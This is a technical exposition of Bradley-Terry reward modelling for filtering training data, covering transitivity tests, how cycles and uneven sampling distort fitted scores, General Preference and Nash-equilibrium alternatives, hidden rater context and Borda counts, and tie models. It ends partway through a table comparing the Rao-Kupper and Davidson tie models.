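Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of preferring A to C are the sum of the log-odds of preferring A to B and B to C. When both are non-negative, their sum is at least as large as either one, so preferences that fit the model always satisfy strong transitivity, and therefore moderate and weak transitivity. These conditions only set a minimum for the probability of preferring A to C, while Bradley-Terry determines its exact value from the other two probabilities.

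| Condition | A over C, if A beats B and B beats C 73.1% of the time each | A over C, if A beats B 60% and B beats C 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least 50% | at least 50% |
| Moderate | at least 73.1% | at least 60% |
| Strong | at least 73.1% | at least 80% |
| Bradley-Terry | exactly 88.1% | exactly 85.7% |

Preferences can fail the Bradley-Terry condition and still have a clear order. For A over C, the Gaussian curve gives 89.1 percent, which satisfies strong transitivity, while Bradley-Terry gives 88.1 percent. Telling the two apart would take several thousand verdicts, and the difference would hardly affect a filter. A cycle violates even weak transitivity and would harm the filter far more.

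### Testing a single triple

The additive rule gives a direct test. Let $w_{AB}$ be the number of times raters preferred A to B, and add up the observed log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A:

$$L = \ln\frac{w_{AB}}{w_{BA}} + \ln\frac{w_{BC}}{w_{CB}} + \ln\frac{w_{CA}}{w_{AC}}$$

If Bradley-Terry holds, $L$ differs from zero only because of sampling noise. Its standard error is roughly the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the six counts. A value of $L$ more than about two standard errors from zero is evidence against the model.

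Suppose 100 raters judge each pair, and they prefer A to B 73 times and B to C 73 times, but A to C only 78 times, about ten fewer than the model predicts. $L$ is 0.72 with a standard error of 0.40, so the result is 1.8 standard errors from zero and could still be due to chance. With 200 verdicts per pair and the same percentages, it would be 2.6 standard errors from zero. Detecting even a fairly large failure among three answers therefore takes hundreds of verdicts.

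This test doesn't distinguish a cycle from a milder failure. In the example, raters clearly put A above B and B above C, and only the size of the last gap conflicts with the model. To establish a cycle, a developer has to show that all three majorities are real. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 7 times out of 10 each, $L$ is 2.1 standard errors from zero, which counts against Bradley-Terry. But raters choosing at random would prefer A to B at least 7 times out of 10 with 17 percent probability, and the same holds for the other two pairs, so any of the three majorities could be due to chance. With 21 wins out of 30 for each pair, that probability drops to about 2 percent.

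### Counting circular triads

With many candidates and one verdict per pair, the usual approach is to count circular triads, meaning triples in which each answer beats one of the others. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith gave a shortcut in 1940. In a transitive triple, exactly one answer beats both of the others. An answer with $s_i$ wins is the top of $s_i(s_i-1)/2$ such triples, so the number of circular triads among $n$ answers is

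$$d = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{s_i(s_i - 1)}{2}$$

If raters judge all six pairs of A, B, C and D and the higher-scoring answer always wins, the win counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Summing $w(w-1)/2$ over the win counts $w$ gives 4, which equals the total number of triples, so the number of circular triples, $d$, is 0. If D beats A and nothing else changes, the counts are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and $d$ is 2. This is the maximum for four answers, although only one of the six verdicts is out of order.

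Some circular triads are bound to appear even if Bradley-Terry is exactly right. For answers A, B and C with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probability of a circular result from single verdicts is

$$0.731 \times 0.731 \times 0.119 + 0.269 \times 0.269 \times 0.881 = 0.127$$

The two products, one for each direction around the loop, are equal, which restates the additive rule. The four triples in the running example together produce an average of 0.38 circular triads, compared with 1 if raters flipped coins. A developer can get the right baseline for any set of candidates by fitting scores, simulating verdicts from those scores many times, and counting the circular triads in each simulation.

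Bradley-Terry can also be tested without fitting the model, because it limits how often a triple can be circular. The probability is highest when all three answers are equally good, and it is then 25 percent. The same limit holds for any preferences that satisfy strong transitivity. A developer could therefore collect one verdict on each pair in 300 separate triples, and a circular share well above 25 percent would rule out both Bradley-Terry and strong transitivity. If preferences form a cycle in which each link holds 70 percent of the time, 37 percent of triples are circular. But a share above the limit doesn't prove that preferences are cyclic. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and raters are evenly split between A and C, half the triples are circular and weak transitivity still holds.

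Ordinary reward-model data, with one comparison per answer, contain no triples, so a developer has to collect comparisons specially for these tests.

### What the fit does with a cycle

Suppose the cycle is real, and raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A 70 percent of the time each. With 100 comparisons per pair, each answer wins 70 times against one rival and 30 times against the other, or 100 times out of 200. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each answer's expected number of wins equal its actual number, which here requires all three scores to be equal. The fitted model therefore predicts an even split for every pair, and best-of-K can only choose among the three at random.

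Now suppose raters compare A and B 100 times and each of the other pairs 10 times, with the same percentages. C wins 10 comparisons out of 20, so its score must lie midway between the other two. A wins 73 out of 110. If $g$ is the gap between A and B, the fit has to satisfy

$$100\,\sigma(g) + 10\,\sigma(g/2) = 73$$

which gives $g \approx 0.71$. The fit ranks A first, C second and B third. It predicts that A beats C 59 percent of the time, although raters prefer C 70 percent of the time, and it also gets the order of B and C wrong. Only the heavily sampled pair comes out right.

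| Pair with 100 comparisons (others have 10) | Fitted order | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, C, B | 0.71 |
| B and C | B, A, C | 0.71 |
| C and A | C, B, A | 0.71 |

The raters have the same preferences in every row, but the answer that enters the kept set depends on which pair the developer sampled most. The scores would not look suspicious, because a gap of 0.71 is ordinary.

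Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general result. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss is equivalent to minimizing

$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{ij} \,\|\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)\big)$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the true probability that raters prefer $i$ to $j$ and $n_{ij}$ is how often they compare the two. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only if they match. If some set of scores reproduces every $P_{ij}$, the fit finds it regardless of the $n_{ij}$, provided the comparisons connect all the answers. If no such scores exist, the fit is a compromise that is most accurate for the most frequently compared pairs.

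More data of the same kind doesn't remove the error. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 16 items. They compared a set of preferences that followed the Bradley-Terry model with one they had altered to violate it without changing the best-fitting scores. As they increased the data from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the altered one. The scores converged to the same values in both cases, so a developer who checked only for convergence would have missed the remaining error.

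Sampling affects real reward models too. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers. They also measured what they call connectivity, which is high when the training comparisons determine the scores that matter for the test pairs. HH-RLHF produced wider score gaps than the Reddit preference dataset SHP (10.8 against 8.8), but had much lower connectivity and was less accurate (74.0 against 78.4 percent). Training on UltraFeedback's own pairs gave 82.2 percent accuracy. These results are evidence about coverage rather than cycles, because an existing scalar reward model labeled the test pairs and its labels are always transitive.

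For the same reason, a reward model can change when the model generating the candidates changes. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a score summarizes how an answer compares with the other answers in the training data. If a newer model produces a different mix of answers, refitting on them can change an old answer's rank, even though no rater has changed their mind.

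Some datasets fit Bradley-Terry because of how developers assemble them. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model is exactly right if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers are drawn independently from two separate distributions. This happens if a strong model writes every winner, a weak model writes every loser, and nobody judges the pairs. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the strong model's probability of writing it and the weak model's. That ratio may have little to do with the answer's quality, so a good fit is not evidence of good labels. Pukdee and colleagues also warn that Bradley-Terry may fit poorly when someone creates each winner by editing the loser, because the two answers are then closely related.

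### How often people's preferences form cycles

The best-known evidence of cycles in human choice is psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He displayed the chance as a shaded part of a disk and the prize as a number, so the difference in chances between neighboring gambles was hard to see. Some participants chose the larger prize between neighbors but the better chance between the two extremes, and together these choices form a cycle. The eight participants in the main experiment judged every pair 20 times. Tversky had selected them from 18 people because they seemed prone to this pattern, so the experiment shows that cycles can occur but doesn't measure how common they are.

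Later researchers doubted that most of the eight participants had cyclic preferences. Someone with no preference between two options will pick a given one at least 14 times out of 20 in about 6 percent of cases. Each participant judged ten pairs, so some apparent majorities would arise by chance. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalyzed the data in *Statistical Issues in Measurement* (1985) and found a significant violation of weak transitivity for only one of the eight.

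Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued instead in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a person may always have a transitive ranking in mind but not always the same one. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A), so the probabilities of the three choices can't add up to more than 2. A cycle in which each choice has a probability of 65 percent violates weak transitivity but could come from someone whose ranking changes, or from several raters who are each transitive, while one with probabilities of 70 percent could not, because they add up to 2.1. In new experiments with 18 people, Regenwetter and his colleagues found that changing but transitive rankings explained nearly all the choices.

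This research suggests that one person's preferences rarely form strong cycles. But it used gambles that differ in two simple ways, whereas answers to a prompt can differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else. Whether a cycle comes from confused or changing preferences also doesn't matter for a filter, because the fit depends only on the probabilities.

### Cycles in language-model judges

Language models increasingly supply the comparisons, and their verdicts contain many cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) represents a judge's verdicts on the answers to a prompt as a graph, with an arrow for each result, and looks for cyclic groups, in which a path along the arrows leads from any answer to any other. When Qwen2.5-Max was the judge, 68 percent of answers belonged to such groups.

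That figure differs from the share of circular triples, and it can make a judge look much less consistent than it is. In the running example, a single verdict for D over A puts all four answers in one cyclic group and raises the measure from 0 to 100 percent. Judges also tend to favor one position in the prompt, either first or second. If swapping the order changes the verdict, the pair counts as a tie, with arrows in both directions. When A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, all three belong to a cyclic group even though the judge did not prefer C to A overall.

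*ELSPR* reduces intransitivity by cleaning the data used to train judges. It arranges each cyclic group of answers into a ranking and deletes the verdicts that conflict with it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct placed 64.3 percent of answers in cyclic groups after fine-tuning on the raw verdicts, compared with 50.5 percent after fine-tuning on the cleaned ones. But agreement with human judgments rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly transitive.

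Deleting verdicts can also hide a real cycle. If a developer drops the comparisons between C and A from the 70 percent example, the remaining data fit Bradley-Terry perfectly. The fitted model then ranks A above B above C and predicts that A beats C 84 percent of the time, although raters prefer C 70 percent of the time. Deletion makes more sense when repeated verdicts show that the comparison that created the cycle was noise.

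*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yi Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how non-transitive verdicts affect rankings of whole models. It examined AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares every model's answers with those of one baseline model, and found that the ranking changed with the choice of baseline. Rankings were more reliable when the judge compared every pair of models and the researchers fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0 to 96.4 percent. The judge's preferences remained non-transitive, but comparing all the pairs reduced the effect on the ranking.

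### A model that can represent cycles

One alternative to scoring each answer separately is a network that reads both answers and outputs a preference probability. It can represent any pattern of preferences, including cycles. But, like a generative judge, it has to evaluate every pair, and its output may depend on the order of the answers.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which evaluates each answer once and gives it a short vector. In the simplest version, answer $i$ gets two numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the log-odds of $i$ over $j$ are

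$$s(i \succ j) = x_i y_j - y_i x_j$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ reverses the sign of the log-odds, so the order of the answers in the input can't matter. If $y$ is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to $x_i - x_j$, which is Bradley-Terry with $x$ as the score. If all the vectors have length 1, the log-odds are the sine of the angle from $i$ to $j$. Placing A, B and C 120 degrees apart gives log-odds of $\sin 120° = 0.866$ for A over B, B over C and C over A. Each of these preferences has a probability of 70.4 percent, so the cycle is almost exactly the example that Bradley-Terry can't represent.

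A longer vector consists of several such pairs of numbers, and the model adds up their contributions with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of length $2n$ can represent any pattern of preferences among $n$ answers. In practice they used lengths of 2 to 8. The network runs once per candidate, as with an ordinary reward model, and computing the pairwise probabilities then requires only simple arithmetic.

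In a test on cyclic preferences, the General Preference Model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50.0 and 62.9 percent right. No ranking of three answers in a cycle can get more than 66.7 percent of the comparisons right. But the researchers constructed the cycles, for example by ordering A and B by their honesty ratings and B and C by their helpfulness ratings. The four datasets had only 216 to 363 examples each, and the test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs. The result shows that the model can represent cycles, but it doesn't establish that ordinary preference data contain enough of them to matter.

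On RewardBench, the best General Preference Model built from a 2-billion-parameter base scored 82.3, compared with 74.9 for Bradley-Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter base, the scores were 91.9 and 90.6. RewardBench has only two answers per prompt and so contains no cycles, which means the improvement presumably comes from something other than modeling cycles, such as the extra flexibility of the vectors during training.

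Training language models on the scores gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds with each kind of preference model and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with a reference model's. With their own optimization method and the 8-billion-parameter preference models, the win rate was 41.5 percent for the General Preference Model and 38.6 percent for Bradley-Terry. But the answers averaged 3,249 tokens with the General Preference Model and 1,969 with Bradley-Terry. After adjustment for length, Bradley-Terry led 40.4 to 39.0 percent, and it also led after the final round in the other three settings they tested.

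A filter still has to turn the vectors into a decision. Zhang and colleagues average each answer's log-odds over all K candidates for the prompt, including itself, which again gives one number per answer. If the vectors are accurate, this average doesn't depend directly on which pairs raters judged. But for the even cycle, all three averages are zero, so the filter has no best answer to keep even though the model represents the cycle correctly.

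### Selecting by win rate or equilibrium

When every pair has a probability, the simplest rule is to keep the answer with the highest expected win rate against the other candidates. If every pair gets the same number of comparisons, this rule ranks the answers in the same order as a Bradley-Terry fit, so its advantage is protection against uneven sampling. It requires a judgment on every pair, or a preference model that can supply the missing judgments.

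A candidate's win rate depends on which other candidates the model generates. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time, and similar answers have even odds against each other. If six of ten candidates are similar to B, two to A and two to C, the expected win rates are 58 percent for A, 50 for B and 42 for C, counting each answer as even against itself. A comes first because it usually beats the most common kind of answer. If most of the candidates were similar to A, C would come first.

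Munos and colleagues use game theory to remove this dependence. Two players each choose a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers, and the payoff is the probability that a rater prefers the first player's answer to the second's. The aim is to find

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which is the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. By symmetry, no other policy beats it more than half the time. Frequent answers gain nothing from being frequent, because the opponent can choose any distribution.

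For the 70 percent cycle, the equilibrium picks A, B and C with probability one third each. Any fixed choice would lose to one of the others 70 percent of the time. In an uneven cycle of three, each answer's share is proportional to how far the probability between the *other* two is from 50 percent. If A beats B 90 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent and C beats A 60 percent, the distances are 40, 10 and 10 points, and the equilibrium is

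$$\pi^*(A) = \tfrac{1}{6}, \qquad \pi^*(B) = \tfrac{1}{6}, \qquad \pi^*(C) = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Ranking by expected win rate would put A first, because A wins 65 percent of its comparisons against B and C, while C wins only half of its own. The equilibrium favors C because C beats A, which would otherwise be the strongest answer. So the two rules favor different answers for training, and the preferences alone can't show which rule is right.

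To use the equilibrium, a filter solves a small linear program for each prompt and draws the kept answer at random with the resulting probabilities. If one candidate beats all the others, it gets probability 1 and the rule works like best-of-K. Otherwise the kept set is more varied, which weakens selection but avoids treating an arbitrary member of a cycle as the best.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is also more stable. When a cycle is nearly even, a tiny change in preferences can move the highest score from one answer to another, while the equilibrium probabilities change gradually. But with only two candidates, a drop from 51 to 49 percent in the preference for one moves all the equilibrium probability to the other. A KL penalty for drifting from a reference model smooths such jumps, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the penalty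 also guarantees a single equilibrium.

The original method is a form of reinforcement learning. Each answer from the model being trained is compared with one from a blend of that model and its initial version, and the reward is the probability that the trained model's answer wins. Munos and colleagues tried the method on text summarization, with PaLM 2 Large judging the summaries, and considered the results promising. They didn't test whether the equilibrium works as a rule for selecting training data.

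### When a good ranking is enough

Best-of-K needs only order consistency, meaning that the scores rank answers correctly, so a developer can reasonably defend Bradley-Terry even when its probabilities are wrong. This defense holds if preferences satisfy strong transitivity and raters compare every pair equally often. Under strong transitivity, if answer A beats answer B, then A does at least as well as B against every other answer. With equal sampling, A therefore wins at least as many comparisons as B in total, and the fitted scores rank answers by total wins.

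Moderate transitivity does not guarantee that a Bradley-Terry fit will rank first the response that raters prefer to each alternative. Suppose A beats both B and C 55 percent of the time, and B beats C 95 percent of the time. A wins a majority against each, but with 100 comparisons per pair, B wins 140 times and A wins 110. The fit therefore scores B about 0.44 above A, whereas an equilibrium filter would keep A. Some developers might prefer B because it wins more often overall, but they should know that the score measures overall wins rather than head-to-head results.

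Equal sampling matters just as much. Suppose raters prefer A to B 55 percent of the time, but the data contain no direct comparisons of the two. Instead, A beats C 60 percent of the time, C beats D 60 percent of the time, and B beats D 90 percent of the time. These numbers are consistent with strong transitivity. Adding the log-odds along each chain puts A 0.81 above D and B 2.20 above D, so the filter keeps B even though raters prefer A. Reward-model data are much closer to this case than to a full tournament, in which every pair is compared.

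According to Pukdee and colleagues, a model orders two answers correctly under any sampling plan if the error in its fitted gap between them is smaller than the true gap. This assumes that a true score exists, but the same logic applies if the target is some other measure of quality. A moderately wrong model therefore still orders answers correctly when they differ greatly in quality, but it may misorder near-ties. This is a stronger defense of using Bradley-Terry to remove clearly bad answers than of using it to pick the best of 30 good ones.

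The effect of a cycle also depends on where it falls in the ranking. Suppose A beats B, C and D 80 percent of the time each, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B 70 percent of the time each. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for every pair gives B, C and D the same score and puts A 1.39 above them. Best-of-K keeps only A, so the cycle doesn't affect it, but a rule that keeps the top two has to choose the second answer arbitrarily from B, C and D.

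## Comparing across raters, qualities and prompts

Scores can be misleading even when the comparisons contain no cycles, because a filter also assumes comparability, meaning that any two candidates can be placed on one common scale. That scale has to mean the same thing across raters, prompts, and qualities such as safety and usefulness. To keep only good answers, the developer also needs a point on the scale that marks where "good enough" begins. Comparisons can meet one of these requirements and fail the others.

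### Counting votes and weighing them

Suppose 60 percent of raters mildly prefer answer A to answer B. For them A has a utility of 1, in the sense of how much good it does them, and B has a utility of 0. The other 40 percent strongly prefer B, which has a utility of 10 for them, against 0 for A. If every rater picks the answer they like better, A wins 60 percent of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry fit puts A ahead by

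$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405$$

Mean utility is 0.6 for A and 4 for B, so best-of-K keeps the answer that does much less good on average.

More verdicts of the same kind would not help. If the second group's utility for B were 1 instead of 10, every verdict would stay the same, but A would now have the higher mean (0.6 against 0.4). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that no algorithm that sees only comparisons can always rank answers by mean utility, even with unlimited data. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a verdict but is not given to the reward model, such as which group a rater belongs to. Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for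 low-income students. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but does much more harm to the students who need the money.

Raters whose choices vary do reveal something about how strongly they feel. If both groups chose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with utilities as scores, the first group would pick A only 73.1 percent of the time and the second would almost always pick B, so B would win 56 percent of comparisons overall. But the logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps, so utilities of 10 and 100 produce practically the same choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that no method that minimizes an average loss over the data can reliably estimate how much the score gap between two answers varies among raters, unless the data include information about the raters.

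Mean utility may not be the right target for a developer anyway. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous, and there is no agreed way to compare one person's utility with another's. A developer shouldn't read a score gap of 0.405 as a measure of how much better A is, because it reflects how many raters preferred A.

Pooled comparisons can also fail to fit Bradley-Terry even when each group's comparisons fit it exactly. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In the first, A scores 3 points above B, and B and C are level. In the second, A and B are level, and B scores 3 points above C. A beats B 95.3 percent of the time in the first group and 50 percent in the second, or 72.6 percent overall. B also beats C 72.6 percent of the time overall. From these two figures, Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats C 87.6 percent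 of the time. But A is 3 points above C in both groups, so A actually beats C 95.3 percent of the time.

In this case only the size of a gap is wrong. With three equal groups of raters, the pooled preferences can fail to give any consistent order. If one group ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B, then two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

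### The fit as a Borda count

The main theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues extends the ranking by total wins to pooled raters. It shows that the fit ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers the answer to another answer. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower. The theorem assumes unlimited data, scores that can take any value, and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

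An answer's Borda count is also its percentile among the candidates, averaged over raters. How strongly a rater prefers one answer to another therefore affects their counts only through how many other candidates the rater ranks between them. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank four answers A, B, C, D, and 40 percent rank them B, C, D, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, so A's Borda count is 0.6. B loses to A but beats C and D in everyone's ranking, so its count is (0.4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.8, and the fit puts B first. If A and B were the only candidates, the same raters' preferences would put A first.

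*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a defect inherited from the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Whether it is a defect here is debatable, because B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40 percent.

Voters can also manipulate a Borda count. If the majority in the example falsely reports the ranking A, D, C, B, B's count falls to 0.4 and A comes first with 0.6. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but organized users of a chatbot that trains on their feedback might.

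Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, apart from some unusual distributions, the fit ranks answers by mean utility if raters' departures from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Controversial answers violate this condition because opinions about them are more spread out than opinions about other answers.

### When some pairs are more common than others

Developers rarely draw pairs uniformly. They usually sample two answers from a model, so the kinds of answer that the model writes most often also appear in the most comparisons. If the two answers are independent draws and the model writes answer $j$ with probability $q_j$, the best-fitting scores satisfy

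$$\sum_j q_j\, \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_j q_j\, P(i \succ j)$$

for every answer $i$, counting each answer as even against itself. The left side rises with $r_i$ in the same way for every answer, so the order of the scores must match the order of the right side. The right side is the answer's win rate against a random draw from the model. With equal $q_j$, this gives the Borda order again.

In the four-answer example, changing how often the model writes each answer can change the ranking. If it writes A and B 45 percent of the time each, and C and D 5 percent each, A wins 55.5 percent of the time against a random draw and B wins 50.5 percent, so A now comes first. B led under equal sampling only because C and D, which it always beats, made up two thirds of its opponents.

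Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this departure in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, using a setting where they could calculate the right answer. A small language model predicts the probabilities of 12 possible outcomes when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past another object. A judge picks which of two candidate outcomes is closer to what happened, and training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the model's own probabilities. Most candidates came from the model's predictions, so the pairs were far from uniform. The resulting order differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 test conditions.

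The paper's larger finding is an error in the size of the scores. Training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the given condition, although the model had been accurate beforehand. More comparisons didn't remove the error. Neither did uniform pairs, so it has a different cause from the change in order. An outcome wins a comparison by being close to what happened, so it can win often without ever happening. A loss function that accounted for the judge's rule learned from the same comparisons without this error.

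The damage to a filter may be limited, because the model's most likely outcome still matched the true one in about 94 percent of conditions. Best-of-K would mostly have kept the right item, but a rule that depended on the probabilities would have made serious errors. These results come from one simulated task with one model and one rule-based judge, so the figure of 107 out of 153 is a poor guide to how often reward models depart from Borda order.

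### Finding out why raters disagree

If pooling raters is the problem, ordinary comparison data usually can't support the natural remedy of dividing them into types and fitting scores for each type. For example, half the raters in one population might rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while in a second population all six possible orders are equally common. Raters split evenly on every pair in both populations, so the comparisons don't distinguish the two, and all three answers get equal scores. But B is the favorite of a third of raters in the second population and of nobody in the first.

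Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report the general result that pairwise comparisons can't identify the mix of rater types, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. In the example, a few dozen full rankings would be enough to tell the populations apart, since only two of the six orders would ever appear in the first. Recording who made each verdict also helps, because one person's verdicts on all three pairs amount to a ranking if they are consistent. Raheja and Pochhi credit the general result to Qin and colleagues. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, cite Chidambaram and colleagues (2025) for a very similar result.

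Saravanan and colleagues ask a simpler question, which is whether disagreement about a single pair reflects lasting differences between people at all. They code a preference for the first answer as +1, a preference for the second as −1, and anything else, such as a tie or a refusal to choose, as 0. Three quantities then describe the pair. The average response is $\mu$, the share of zeros is $\alpha$, and $\tau$ is the variance between raters in their own average responses. When the interface forces a choice, they assume that raters who would have answered 0 flip a fair coin. The forced verdicts reveal $\mu$, because the first answer wins with probability $(1+\mu)/2$. All they reveal about the other two is that

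$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

For a 60–40 split, $\mu$ is 0.2. The share of raters without a preference could be anything from 0 to 80 percent, and $\tau$ anything from 0 to 0.96. Two cheap additions to the data narrow this down. The developer can ask some raters to judge the same pair twice, and can let some of them decline to choose. An even split shows how these work:

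| Why the verdicts split 50–50 | Two different raters disagree | One rater gives two different verdicts | Raters decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Raters form two fixed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The gap between the first two percentages is always $\tau/2$. In the 60–40 example with mild and strong preferences, two different raters disagree 48 percent of the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so $\tau$ is 0.96, the maximum.

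The three causes call for different responses. If individual raters are inconsistent, more verdicts will average out the noise. If groups of raters have opposing preferences, a single score hides the disagreement, and the developer has to decide whose preferences the kept set should follow. If nobody has a preference, the pair contains no useful information about which item should rank higher.

Measuring all this for every pair would take a lot of verdicts. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, with 512 ordinary verdicts per pair, and their formal guarantee requires thousands. Estimating an average over the whole dataset takes far fewer. Because $\tau/2$ is the difference between two disagreement rates, a developer could get a good estimate of the average $\tau$ from a few thousand pairs, with one rater judging each pair twice and another judging it once. The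 rater must have forgotten the first verdict before giving the second, or raters will look more consistent than they are.

### Safer or more useful

Hidden context can also arise within a single rater's judgment. Suppose answer A explains a chemistry procedure in full and answer B leaves out a hazardous step, so A is more useful and B is safer. A rater who has to choose one must decide how much weight to give safety relative to usefulness, and the verdict doesn't record that decision.

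If different raters receive different instructions, the proportion of labels of each kind determines how the qualities are traded off, and that proportion may depend only on which annotation project had the larger budget. Suppose A scores 1 point above B for usefulness and 2 points below it for safety. Raters who judge usefulness prefer A 73.1 percent of the time, and raters who judge safety prefer it 11.9 percent of the time. If half the labels are of each kind, A wins 42.5 percent of comparisons and the filter keeps B. If three quarters are usefulness labels, A wins 57.8 percent and the filter keeps A. A ranks above B once usefulness labels pass 62 percent of the total.

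Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has this structure. For about half its pairs, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half they chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, each reward model scored a safe answer and a harmful one.

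One remedy that has been tried is distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. One version gives every answer a mean and a spread, which is Thurstone's law with unequal spreads. The other, the categorical version, gives a probability for each of several fixed score levels. A developer can then rank answers by the 1st percentile of their possible scores, which penalizes answers that do well by one standard and badly by another.

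| Reward model | Labels | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by low point | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
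| Categorical, ranked by low point | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful answer higher for a quarter of the prompts. The distributional models did worse when answers were ranked by their mean scores, so the whole benefit came from ranking by the low point of each range. In the version with a mean and a spread, differences between answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels alone and 77 percent with harmlessness labels alone, but only 53 percent with both. A developer could treat a drop like this as a sign that a dataset mixes standards, even if nobody recorded which pairs came from which instruction.

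When the records do exist, a more direct solution is to fit a separate score for each quality. The developer can then make the tradeoff explicit, for example by requiring a minimum safety score and ranking the remaining answers by usefulness. However, separate scores alone don't rank every pair of candidates. If A scores higher on one quality and B on the other, somebody has to choose a rule for ranking them.

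### Ties and answers that raters can't compare

Bradley-Terry gives no probability to a tie. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with three-way preferences, points out that methods based on Bradley-Terry must either discard tied pairs or treat one answer as the winner. Discarding ties loses evidence that the two scores are close, and picking an arbitrary winner pushes those scores apart.

Statisticians extended the model to ties long ago. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967 that raters declare a preference only if the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold. With strengths $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and a constant $\theta \ge 1$, the probability that $i$ wins outright is

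$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + \theta p_j} = \sigma(r_i - r_j - \ln\theta)$$

and a tie takes whatever probability the two possible wins leave over. Roger Davidson's version of 1970 gives the tie a strength of its own, proportional to the geometric mean of the two answers' strengths:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j + \nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}{p_i + p_j + \nu\sqrt{p_i p_j}}$$

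Both reduce to Bradley-Terry when ties are impossible, at $\theta = 1$ or $\nu = 0$. With $\theta = 2$ and $\nu = 1$, equally good answers tie a third of the time under either model, but the models differ as the gap grows:

| Score gap | Rao-Kupper: better wins / tie / worse wins | Davidson: better wins / tie / worse wins |
|---|---|---|
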